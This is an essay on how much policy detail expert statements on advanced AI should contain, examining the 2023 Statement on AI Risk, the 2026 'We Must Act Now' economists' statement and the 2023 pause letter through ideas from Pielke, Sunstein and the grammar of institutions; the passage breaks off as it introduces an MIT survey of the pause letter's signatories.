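# How Specific Expert Statements on Advanced AI Should Be About Policy

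## What expert statements are for and what makes a recommendation specific

An expert statement is a short public text that named specialists sign together to tell the public or governments what they believe or want. Statements on advanced AI range from a single sentence about danger, like the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of 2023, to open letters that ask governments for particular measures. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed *We Must Act Now*, a statement about the economic effects of AI. It is 88 words long, according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see*.

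Whoever drafts such a text has to decide how much policy to put in it. Drafters can name policy instruments, such as a licence, a tax, a treaty, an audit duty or a ban, or they can describe only the problem and leave the choice of instruments to others. General wording lets people who disagree about remedies sign the same statement, but officials may find nothing in it to act on, and a signatory may later see her name attached to a measure she dislikes. Specific wording gives officials something to act on, but it may lose signatures and go out of date. The decision matters because a statement has no legal force, so any influence it has comes from who signed it and exactly what it says.

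### Five purposes

How much detail a statement needs depends on what its drafters want from it.

Experts who issue a statement may only want to create common knowledge, which means that people know what the experts think, know that others know it, and know that this is mutual. A researcher who worries in private may keep quiet because he thinks his colleagues are calm, while they keep quiet for the same reason. A public list of names shows them that they share the worry. The Center for AI Safety said that creating common knowledge was one aim of its 2023 statement. Wording serves this aim when it is short enough to repeat word for word and has only one meaning. If it can be read two ways, the public learns that several hundred people signed it but not what they believe.

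Drafters who want to put an issue on the agenda need a little more: a subject, a reason for urgency and somebody to address. *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026), organised by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, warns that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. It asks economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study transformative AI (AI that changes the economy or society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did) and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it. Fortune (2026) remarked that the text does not claim to have answers. Agenda-setting hardly requires them, and a detailed remedy could even hurt, since the argument would then be about the remedy.

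The same text also shows that a coalition supports it. *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (Axios, 2026) reported two days after the release that the list was nearing 2,000 names, including Paul Krugman from the political left and Niall Ferguson and Tyler Cowen from the right. The Next Web found the signatures more interesting than the warning. Drafters who want to show such a coalition look for wording that known opponents can accept, so the text narrows towards what those opponents agree on. But if a sentence is so mild that anybody would sign it, readers learn nothing from the breadth of the list.

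Recommending a policy, by contrast, gives drafters reason to be specific. They want a legislator's staff to be able to start work from the text, and somebody else will fill in any detail they leave out. The 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development is an example. Signatories often don't support every line of such a text, though readers tend to assume they do. *Why They're Worried*, a survey of the pause letter's earliest signatories, starts from the observation that even those signatories did not agree with every line.

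Signatories can also bind themselves, in which case the wording changes from "governments should" to "we will". A well-worded commitment names something that each signatory controls and that outsiders can check. Whether a statement binds its signatories is separate from how specific it is. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes three properties of international agreements: obligation (whether the rule legally binds the parties), precision (whether it leaves no doubt about the conduct it requires) and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply it). Each can vary independently. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was moderately precise but explicitly not binding. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer of 1985 was binding, but most of its substantive commitments were in general, even hortatory, language. Similarly, a group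 of experts can describe a measure in detail without committing to anything, and a company can bind itself to a very general promise.

States often choose softer texts on purpose, as Abbott and Snidal (2000) emphasise in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*. Precise rules can also follow a soft text later. Two years after the Vienna Convention, governments added the Montreal Protocol, whose rules Abbott and colleagues describe as quite precise and elaborate. That precedent is attractive to drafters who want to begin with a principle and add the details later, but the ozone negotiators had a treaty to return to. People who sign an open letter have no such process for adding details unless somebody creates one.

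### Six elements of specificity

A rough measure of a recommendation's specificity is how many of six things it settles: the actor, the action, the object (what the action applies to), the date or trigger, the enforcement (what happens to those who do not comply), and the ending or revision (how the measure stops or changes).

Five of the six have close counterparts in political science. *A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) proposed a way to break rules into parts. *People Don't Talk in Institutional Statements* (Watkins and Westphal, 2015) explains the parts with one of Ostrom's examples: all villagers must not let their animals trample the irrigation channels, or else the owner of the livestock pays a fine. The villagers are the "who", "must not" is the verb of duty, trampling is the "what", the channels supply the condition (animals may trample elsewhere), and the fine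 is the "or else". Later researchers added the object as a separate part. A rule without the "or else" is a norm, and a norm without the verb of duty is only a shared strategy. By this definition, a recommendation of the form "governments should do X" is a norm unless it states a consequence for not doing X.

The grammar has no separate element for how a rule ends, although one could write an expiry date among its conditions. The ending should be listed separately when the technology changes quickly, because a measure that fits today's AI systems may not fit those in use five years from now.

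An invented example shows what each element adds. It starts with a sentence that hardly anyone would refuse to sign. The right-hand column is a guess at who might drop out as elements are added.

| Element added | What the text now contains | Who might decline to sign |
|---|---|---|
| None | Governments should make AI safe. | Almost nobody |
| Actor | The national AI regulator should make AI safe. | People who prefer existing agencies, an international body or the courts |
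| Action | The regulator should make developers submit their models to an independent safety test. | People who prefer legal liability, or a ban; people who doubt that the tests measure safety |
| Object | The duty covers every model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. | People who worry about small models; people who think computing power a poor guide to danger |
| Date or trigger | It starts on 1 January 2028 and applies before each model's release. | People who find 2028 too late, or too early for the testers; people who fear accidents inside the company before release |
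| Enforcement | A developer that fails to comply pays up to 5 per cent of its yearly revenue. | Some employees and executives of AI companies; people who want criminal penalties |
| Ending or revision | The duty lapses after five years unless parliament renews it. | People who expect the danger to grow and do not trust parliament to renew |

Put together, with "shall" in place of "should", the text reads much like a clause of a law:

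> From 1 January 2028, the national AI regulator shall require developers to submit every model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations to an independent safety test before its release. A developer that fails to comply shall pay a fine of up to 5 per cent of its yearly revenue. This duty lapses after five years unless parliament renews it.

The figure of 10²⁷ is a threshold for the amount of calculation used to train a model, above which the rule applies. People who want no regulation drop out at the first step, and people who want a ban drop out at the next because they find a test too weak. The last step may bring a few people back, since doubtful signatories can more easily accept a measure that expires.

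Agreement also gets harder for a logical reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* notes that the more specific a claim is, the less likely it is to be true. Suppose a signatory is 90 per cent sure that each of the six choices is right, and her doubts about them are independent. Her confidence that all six are right is then 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 per cent. This somewhat overstates the problem, because real doubts overlap (a person who distrusts the regulator probably distrusts its fines as well), and a signatory may support the clause without thinking every part ideal, as long as she prefers it to no rule.

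Drafters can also leave an element open and name who will settle it, for example by writing that the regulator sets the threshold, without giving a number. Abbott and colleagues call imprecise rules with strong delegation a common and effective response to uncertainty, and they cite American and European competition law. The early European rules were mostly quite imprecise, and courts and officials built a rich body of law on them over time. Such a recommendation would score lower on a simple count of elements because it lacks a number, although an official could act on it immediately. The count is also crude because it gives a date the same weight as a penalty.

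### Four things that people call vague

Critics of a statement often call it vague, and the word covers at least four different faults. *Vagueness Inconsistency Interpretation* (2023) explains that, in ordinary use, a remark is vague when it gives less information than the context requires. The same sentence can therefore be informative enough to put a subject on the agenda but too vague to guide a ministry.

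Generality is the most common case. A general term has one clear meaning but covers many things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example of a man who says he will visit his aunt. He has not told us whether she is his mother's sister or his father's, but "aunt" has only one sense. The phrase "safety test" in the invented clause is also general, because it covers both a test of whether an AI system helps with biological weapons and a test of whether it treats job applicants unfairly.

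A statement is ambiguous if readers can understand its wording in more than one way. Suppose experts write that governments should "take control of advanced AI". One signatory may take this to mean that governments should regulate it, and another that they should own and run it. Both can sign in good faith while wanting incompatible things.

Philosophers use "vague" in a narrower sense, for words that have borderline cases, where the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. Their usual example is "tall". "Released" can be vague in the same way. If a company lets two hundred chosen customers use a new model, more facts about the customers may not settle whether it has released the model. A threshold removes such doubts for one word at a time, but someone has to choose where to draw the line. The entry on vagueness suggests that we judge such lines by their simplicity, fit with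 ordinary usage and fruitfulness, since we cannot judge them as true or false. A critic of a threshold of 10²⁷ operations would therefore do better to argue that another line would sort models more usefully than to argue that 10²⁷ is not the "real" point at which models become dangerous.

Silence is simpler than ambiguity or vagueness. The invented clause does not specify who pays for the test or what happens to models already on the market. McGinnis (2021), in *The Power of Interpretation*, a work on constitutional law, also lists gaps separately from ambiguity and vagueness.

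A drafter can fix ambiguity by stating which sense he means, without making the statement less general. To fix generality or silence, he has to make a further choice, which may lose him signatures. These faults also affect signatories differently. If a woman signs a call to "regulate AI" and then learns that the phrase covers a tax she opposes, she has reason to reconsider her view. If she learns instead that others read "control" in another sense, her view can stay the same, but she has lent her name to a cause she never had in mind.

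Solum (2010), in *The Interpretation-Construction Distinction*, argues that context usually settles an ambiguity in a legal text, while borderline cases always require a further decision about the text's effect, often by a court. He allows that some ambiguities are intentional, and that there is then no fact about which sense is correct. No court rules on an expert statement, so journalists, officials and opponents decide what it means in practice. A drafter who keeps a coalition together by leaving two senses in the text lets them choose between those senses.

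### Knowing the danger and knowing the remedy

An expert needs to know more to sign the finished clause than to sign the sentence it began from. A computer scientist may be able to judge what AI models can do and how they fail. But it is for economists, lawyers and people who have run regulatory agencies to judge whether testing works better than legal liability, and whether a fine of 5 per cent would deter a large company. How much delay to accept for a given gain in safety is partly a question of values, on which no expert has special standing. Even *We Must Act Now* needs support from more than one profession, because AI researchers are better placed to judge how powerful the technology may become, and economists to judge what it would do to jobs and living standards.

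The best-known treatment of this problem is *The Honest Broker* (2007), by the political scientist Roger Pielke. In the chapter *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, he argues that scientists choose whether and how they engage in politics, and that the choice has consequences for both science and policy. He describes four ideal roles, which he restates in a later online series of the same title. The pure scientist does research and has no wish to engage. The science arbiter answers a decision maker's factual questions. The issue advocate tries to narrow the available choices, often to one. The honest broker of policy alternatives tries to clarify or widen the choices and leaves the decision to others.

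In a talk reported by The Working Waterfront, Pielke explained the roles by imagining a visitor who asks local people where to eat. A pure scientist gives him the government's guide to a healthy diet. An arbiter suggests three or four places that serve lobster on the water. An advocate sends him to McDonald's, and an honest broker gives him a list. Experts who jointly recommend the invented clause are advocates in this scheme. They would be honest brokers if they instead set out testing, liability and a ban, with the likely consequences of each.

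Pielke calls advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects to what he calls stealth issue advocacy, in which an expert hides a political preference behind a façade of science. Even a short, general warning comes close to this if its drafters already have one remedy in mind and present the text as a plain report of scientific opinion. Pielke also holds that committees make the best arbiters and brokers, because a single person rarely knows everything relevant and everyone has biases. A long list of signatories is not such a committee, since most of them may never have discussed the text with one another.

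Some writers find the scheme too tidy. The Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* raises the question whether scientists who believe that inaction endangers society have a moral duty to promote the policies that seem to follow from their findings. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* argues instead for the "thoughtful partisan" of the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who held that all analysis serves some interests and values over others. A thoughtful partisan admits this and tries to help solve collective problems without narrowing the public's choices. These writers are partly right, because the choice of which danger to warn about already reflects what the experts care about. Still, a computer scientist's signature is much better evidence that a model can help someone build a weapon than that 5 per cent of revenue is the right fine,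 and a drafter who puts both claims in one sentence makes it hard for readers to tell which one the signature supports.

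## The case for a short statement of principle

Drafters can avoid that confusion by asking experts to sign only the claim about danger. People who favour a short statement of principle think this also attracts more signatories. Every remedy in a text gives somebody a reason not to sign, and the public then underestimates how many experts share the worry. These people are content to leave remedies to those who know more about government. Since the signatories never agreed on a remedy, later disagreements over remedies should not undermine the statement.

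Two groups that organised statements have publicly made parts of this case, the Center for AI Safety in May 2023 and four economists in July 2026.

### The Statement on AI Risk

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released its statement on 30 May 2023. The full text that signatories endorsed is a single sentence of 22 words. They state that the world should treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside" other threats to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

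More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). They included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Also on the list were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun of Meta for their work on neural networks. LeCun had not signed, and Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reported that nobody else from Meta had signed, nor had Elon Musk.

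Many signatories came from outside computing. Laurence Tribe teaches constitutional law at Harvard, and Kersti Kaljulaid is a former president of Estonia. Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, can judge the comparison with nuclear war better than most computer scientists can. The environmentalist Bill McKibben told Fortune that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one such challenge in time. The Center for AI Safety's list also includes researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence. These people would have had little reason to sign a text that proposed, for example, an American licensing office.

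Dan Hendrycks, the Center's executive director, explained in interviews why the statement was short. "We didn't want to push for a very large menu of 30 potential interventions," he told Roose, because that "dilutes the message". He wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about the particular risks or how to prevent them. He also told Fortune that in a longer statement "people might object to small details".

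These are separate arguments. A long list loses signatures because an expert who accepts most of the measures may refuse to sign over one of them. Suppose each expert has a 95 per cent chance of accepting any given measure, independently of the rest, and signs only if she accepts them all. About 21 per cent of experts would then sign a list of thirty measures. The true loss would be smaller, since an expert who doubts one measure is more likely to doubt others. But a long list could blur the message even if every expert accepted every item, since each journalist would pick a different item to write about. The coverage in 2023 supports Hendrycks on this second point. The text gave journalists only the risk of extinction to report, and *AI #14*, a newsletter issue from the same week, noted with approval that CNN and the New York Times had both focused on it.

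Hendrycks also told Roose that the letter was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. He said that even people in the field wrongly believed that only "a handful of doomers" held such views. The statement went first to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and then to the large AI laboratories, where some employees signed. That order probably helped, because signing is less risky for an employee when Hinton's name is already on the list. It also helped that employees could read the statement in ten seconds and sign it without having an opinion about licensing.

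Signatories with opinions about licensing were still free to argue for them. A week before the release, Altman and two other OpenAI executives had proposed cooperation among the leading developers, more technical research, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Altman had also supported government licences for makers of the largest models. Nobody endorsed these proposals by signing the Center's sentence. Hendrycks told Fortune that he hoped the statement would inspire "additional thought on policies that could actually reduce these risks".

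Fortune itself was less charitable, arguing that the lack of detail was no doubt a big draw for Altman and Amodei, since the sentence made their technology sound powerful without committing them to anything that could limit their options. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 people had signed the letter calling for a six-month pause, but few of them worked at the leading laboratories. Hendrycks could cite this as evidence that detail deters people from signing. It fits Fortune's account equally well, because the detail in question was a call for the laboratories to stop training their largest models. The three chief executives' signatures therefore show that they were willing to acknowledge the danger in public, which was news at the time, but are weak evidence of what they would give up to reduce it.

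The sentence does exclude some opinions. Critics had attacked the pause letter for drawing attention away from immediate risks and toward possible long-term ones, and Fortune pointed out that this sentence did the same. A researcher who thinks biased or incorrect answers from today's systems matter more could not easily sign it. Nor could someone who thinks the risk of extinction is real but deserves far less attention than pandemics do. The text has almost none of the six elements, since it has no actor, date, enforcement or ending, but it contains a claim about priorities that a reader can dispute. The word "alongside" weakens that claim a little. Roose took it to mean that the risk is "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear war, but a cautious signatory could say she meant only that the risk belongs on the same list.

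### "We Must Act Now"

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, signed the 2023 sentence and three years later helped to organise a statement by economists. His fellow organisers were Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Tom Cunningham of METR (a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do) and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, who was on leave to lead economic studies at Anthropic. Korinek had argued in a December 2025 conference keynote that AI could reshape the economy rapidly, as Buie-Moltz recounts in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

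They published *We Must Act Now* on 13 July 2026. The signatories make three points:

1. AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years".
2. This could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Many people could lose their jobs, but living standards could also rise a great deal.
3. Economists, officials and the people who lead technology companies should begin at once to study these effects. They should also build guardrails and institutions that steer AI so that it "complements humans and benefits society".

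The first two points use "may" and "could", which suits economists because they do not agree on a forecast. A month earlier, the Wall Street Journal had asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected growth, according to Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*. Only the five who expected losses could have signed a prediction of net losses, though any of the 16 might agree that large losses are possible.

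The sixteen Nobel laureates on the list include Daron Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke, according to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn*. Poets&Quants' *Dozens of B-School Profs Warn 'We Must Act Now'* (2026) counted 40 business school professors. Axios highlighted signatories who had worked in economic policy, such as Jason Furman, Gita Gopinath and Gina Raimondo. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed, as did Bengio and LeCun, according to The Next Web. LeCun had not signed the 2023 statement, at least on its first day. He may have found it easier to endorse a text about jobs and living standards than one about extinction. If so, the choice of which danger to warn about helped build the coalition as much as leaving out remedies did.

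The organisers see uncertainty as a reason to speak early. In their Stanford Digital Economy Lab announcement, Korinek said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, but that AI may give them only a few years. He said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Cunningham compared the situation to driving in fog and called for a coordinated effort to bring clarity. According to Platformer, Brynjolfsson told the New York Times that he wanted economists and policymakers to take AI's power to disrupt more seriously, and that better data was one of his highest priorities.

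Economists have good reason to want better data. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, describes an analysis by Torsten Slok, the chief economist of Apollo Global Management, who compared five ways of measuring how exposed a job is to AI. Some are based on what workers do with AI tools, and others on estimates of what the tools could do. The results differ most for the jobs that people most often consider at risk, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing. If economists cannot yet agree on which jobs are exposed, they are in no position to sign a detailed plan to protect them, and it is honest to leave one out. Lichtenberg therefore calls the statement a demand for the means to see clearly rather than a policy platform. That description fits the first half of the third point, on understanding the economics, much better than the second half, on building guardrails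 and steering the technology. Those are tasks for governments and companies, and the signatories want them to start now.

Axios attributed the breadth of the coalition to wording that was "tight and vague". Such wording can take a lot of work, as Acemoglu's signature shows. He has long been sceptical of large claims about AI and productivity, and Brynjolfsson had told Fortune that many of Acemoglu's projections puzzled him. Acemoglu says that the organisers approached him, that he did not feel able to sign the first version, and that he then helped revise it. Noah Smith, an economics blogger who refused to sign, quotes this account in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)* (2026). Acemoglu did not specify which words he changed, but he wrote that he wholeheartedly agreed with the ending, about steering AI to complement humans, and Smith guesses that this was his contribution.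 Brynjolfsson also approached his long-time co-author Andrew McAfee, who edited the text instead of signing it, as McAfee relates in *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*.

The revision speaks well of the process, since a laureate who negotiates the wording presumably means what he signs. It also shows that an 88-word text can contain a policy. The ending has a definite meaning for Acemoglu, who believes that the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task) amounts to "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work" and that somebody has to redirect it. Executives from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the same statement, although their companies are pursuing that kind of AI. They presumably think that general AI can complement people too. The closing phrase is therefore probably ambiguous as well as general, because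 some signatories asked for a change of direction while others may think they endorsed the direction their companies had already taken.

The organisers do not seem to have published a second text with named policies by early October 2026, but Acemoglu has made proposals of his own. In a paper that ETV Bharat's *AI Discussion Should Focus On 'Pro-worker' Systems To Avoid Widening Inequality* (2026) reported on 7 October, he proposes creating demand among companies for tools that help workers, demonstrating that such tools work, opening the market to new business models, and investing in the necessary infrastructure. The other signatories have not endorsed these ideas and need not answer for them. Defenders of short statements think the work should be divided this way.

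### Incompletely theorized agreements

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, a well-known work of legal theory, Sunstein (1995) defends agreements that leave something unsaid. He argues that people who disagree deeply about justice can still decide cases together by agreeing on the result and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without settling the deeper principles.

In a hypothetical case, three judges must decide whether a factory owes money to a neighbour whose well it has polluted. One believes that the law should increase people's overall welfare, another believes that it should protect rights, and the third distrusts both theories and prefers to follow earlier decisions. They might never settle that disagreement, so they ask what should happen to the factory, and find that all three would make it pay. They then look for a reason no broader than they need to support that result, such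 as a rule that whoever pollutes a well must pay for clean water. Their judgment does not explain why the rule is just. If one of them suggests a broader reason and the others object, they drop it and return to the facts of the case.

That last step distinguishes Sunstein's account. His judges move from abstractions on which they disagree to particulars on which they can agree, whereas we might expect people who disagree about particulars to retreat to a general principle they share. Sunstein considers this move to particulars an important source of social stability and a way for people with different convictions to show one another respect.

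*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies the idea to the split in AI policy between researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about much more powerful future systems. Stix and Maas argue that such an agreement makes sense when a disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon and a practical problem is urgent. The two camps could then support the same policy for different reasons. Both might want researchers to take more care before publishing work that others could misuse, one because it fears fraud and misinformation, the other because it fears where the open development of advanced AI may eventually lead. Both might also support limits on hidden means of influencing citizens, the first to restrain companies whose business depends on surveillance, and the second to make it harder for one generation to impose its values on all later ones.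 Stix and Maas also suggest rules for military AI and measures against disinformation.

Stix and Maas expect that the public would be less confused and that officials would receive one proposal from a united group of experts instead of competing proposals from what look like interest groups. The measures might also last longer, because they would not depend on a forecast of how capable AI will become. The argument rests on the stated assumption that a community has more influence when it acts together, which they support with three historical cases. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and arguably missed a chance to engage politicians in the responsible development of their field. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 and agreed on shared standards for research with recombinant DNA. Scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s won over important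 officials and helped prepare the ABM Treaty of 1972. Three chosen cases cannot prove much about influence in general, but both successful groups united around something concrete, which is awkward for defenders of short principles. The biologists agreed on standards for their own research, and the arms-control experts largely agreed on policy goals.

Stix and Maas also see drawbacks. The parties have not explored where their agreement ends, so it may break down without warning when a new question comes up. An early deal on one policy may also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer another. The drawback most relevant to open letters is that the parties may not agree on a policy at all. Stix and Maas count a certification scheme with named safety tests as a policy, but not the statement that developers should ensure responsible AI development. They call settling for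 such a statement the worst of both worlds, because the parties stop arguing openly about principles and still have no policy.

### How well the idea fits the statements

| Case | What people agree on | What they leave open | Who settles the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three judges | The factory pays | Which theory of justice is right | Nobody needs to |
| A certification scheme for AI products | Products must pass named safety tests | Whether present or future dangers matter more | Nobody needs to, for this scheme |
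| A constitutional promise of free speech | The principle | Which speech it protects | Courts and legislatures |
| *Statement on AI Risk* | Extinction from AI deserves high priority | How the danger would arise and what to do about it | Nobody in particular |
| *We Must Act Now* | Leaders should steer AI to complement humans | What steering involves and who does it | Nobody in particular |

The expert statements reverse the kind of agreement described in Sunstein's 1995 article. His judges agree on what will happen to the factory but disagree about why, while the signatories agree on a concern but have not decided what should happen. A defender who cites Sunstein to argue that people can act together without settling everything must address the fact that his judges did settle the practical question.

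The 2023 sentence is somewhat closer to the judges' position than the economists' text is, because its signatories have different reasons for the same ranking. They agree on how important the threat from AI is but, as the magazine *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR 2023) observed, not necessarily on what it might look like. The ranking would count as an outcome if the signatories were addressing a body that sets the world's priorities, but no such body exists.

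Defenders have a better precedent in Sunstein's later work. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes agreements on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech and equality under the law, as well as agreements on particular practices, like those of the judges. Sunstein calls the abstract agreements crucial to making a constitution. Two founders can adopt a free speech clause even if one would allow libel and the other would punish it. If they insisted on settling libel first, they might never have a constitution. An abstract statement that people can sign despite their differences is therefore worth having if it starts a process that later settles the choices it left open.

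Courts provide that process for constitutions, since they have to decide whether the clause protects a man on trial for publishing a pamphlet, but nobody has a duty to decide what "steer AI" requires. The organisers of a statement could make up for this by naming a group to draft proposals and setting a deadline, without changing the signed text.

*We Must Act Now* could also have included the judges' kind of agreement. An economist who expects AI to destroy jobs wants better employment statistics because they would give an early warning, while a colleague who doesn't expect this wants them because they would calm people down. Both could sign a request that national statistical offices collect them without conceding anything about the future of work. Brynjolfsson told the New York Times that better data was among his highest priorities, but the text that nearly 2,000 people signed contains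 only a general call to understand the economics of transformative AI.

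## The case for naming the policy

An official who reads that general call cannot tell which figures the signatories want or who should supply them. For this reason, some people think experts should name the policies they want. They argue that officials can act only on a definite proposal, and that when experts leave the choice of policy open, someone else makes it, often a company with money at stake.

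Naming the policy is also fairer to the signatories. An expert who reads that developers should pay for any harm their models cause, even if they took reasonable care, knows what she would be endorsing and can refuse, but she would have to guess which policies a call for "guardrails" covers. Naming the policy also lets readers see what the experts want, which answers Pielke's complaint about stealth advocacy.

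General wording may also only postpone a disagreement. Acemoglu and an OpenAI executive can both sign a sentence about steering AI, but they would be unlikely to support the same bill to carry it out. Their coalition would split once a legislature began drafting one, which is when their support would matter most.

### Noah Smith's argument

Noah Smith refused to sign *We Must Act Now* because he could not tell what he would be endorsing. His argument has four steps:

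1. The text names no policy.
2. The organisers may later publish a second text that does.
3. The public will associate everyone who signed the first text with the policies in the second, because few people will check who signed which.
4. Signing the first text therefore amounts to endorsing policies that the signatory has not seen.

Smith added that he would consider signing if the organisers made their proposals specific.

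Step 1 is nearly true, since the text contains no specific measure. Yet Smith finds a policy in it. He recognises the closing words about steering AI as the main idea of *Power and Progress*, by Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, and he thinks it is a bad idea. He argues that inventors cannot tell in advance whether a technology will help workers or replace them. James Watt could not have predicted most uses of steam power in 1765, and Hinton predicted the end of human radiologists before a boom in their hiring and pay. Smith also complains that the book never explains who would do the steering. If the text already contains a policy he rejects, he can refuse to sign for that reason alone. The other three steps matter more for an economist who has no objection to the wording.

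Step 2 claims only that a second text may appear, and precedent supports Smith on this point. The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter calling for a pause in AI development, and followed it three weeks later with a paper of policy recommendations. People who organise a statement usually have opinions about policy, and the attention it attracts gives them a good opportunity to publish those opinions.

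Step 3 is also plausible, since readers do blur such distinctions. The public took the pause letter as a warning from people who feared for humanity's survival. MIT News quotes Will Knight of Wired, who read a set of interviews with signatories and reported that relatively few of them worried about such a threat. But misjudging why people signed one text is different from confusing two lists of names, which a journalist can avoid by checking the lists. Organisers can also state that signatories endorse only the words they signed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) opens with a disclaimer of this sort. Smith could answer that few people read disclaimers, and he is probably right about the general public. But an economist's reputation depends mostly on colleagues and economics journalists, who are more likely to check.

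Step 4 does not quite follow, because endorsing a policy is something a person does, and step 3 describes only a mistake that other people make about her. Smith's argument supports a weaker conclusion, that signing carries a risk of appearing to endorse something one rejects. Suppose an economist thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of a second text, a 50 per cent chance that it would contain a measure she rejects, and a 50 per cent chance that people would then blame her for it. Her risk is 15 per cent, which she might accept if she thinks the first text does some good. Smith's figure would be much higher, because he expects the organisers to propose what Acemoglu has proposed. His argument therefore gives him a good reason not to sign, but gives a weaker one to somebody who mostly trusts the organisers.

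Organisers can follow any statement with another that calls for new measures, so specific wording would not altogether remove the risk that people assume a signatory supports them. But it would give her a better defence, because she could point to the measures she signed and show that the new ones are different.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies, dated its letter 22 March 2023. A week later, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Bengio, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and AI company heads Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The Institute now reports 31,810 signatures on its page.

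The signatories complain of an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers cannot understand, predict or reliably control. They ask whether people should automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, and whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans. They think unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. OpenAI had written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increase computing power. The signatories agree and say that point has come.

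"Pause Giant AI Experiments" asks all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and should include all key actors. If the laboratories cannot arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue during the pause.

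The letter also has a list of things that developers and policymakers should bring about in parallel, "at a minimum":

- new and capable regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable AI systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar tools to distinguish real content from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- a system of auditing and certification
- liability for harm caused by AI
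- public funding for technical research on AI safety
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, especially to democracy

The letter is much more specific about the pause than about the items on its list. For the pause, it gives an actor, an action, an object and a starting date. Enforcement is weaker, because the laboratories face no penalty except the prospect of a government moratorium. The pause also has a minimum length but no clear ending, so a reader cannot tell what should happen if the protocols are not ready after six months. The items on the list are mostly headings. People can accept "liability" whether they think developers should always pay or only when they were careless.

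Even the scope of the pause was inexact. In its answers to questions, the Future of Life Institute said that most researchers consider total training computation a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold. It did not specify the threshold, so a laboratory with a model about as large as GPT-4 would have had to decide for itself whether to stop.

The Institute also conceded that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped that the pause would help build the political will for them. Its staff had written the letter in consultation with Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories first heard of the letter when the Institute asked them to sign, so they could only sign it as written or decline, whereas Acemoglu could ask for changes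 to the economists' statement.

### What the signatories thought of the pause

In spring 2023, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested whether people who had signed such a definite request wanted what it requested. *Why They're Worried*, written for a data science course, describes how they emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, a response rate of about 26 per cent. They interviewed 21 people, and others filled in one of two forms. The respondents came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

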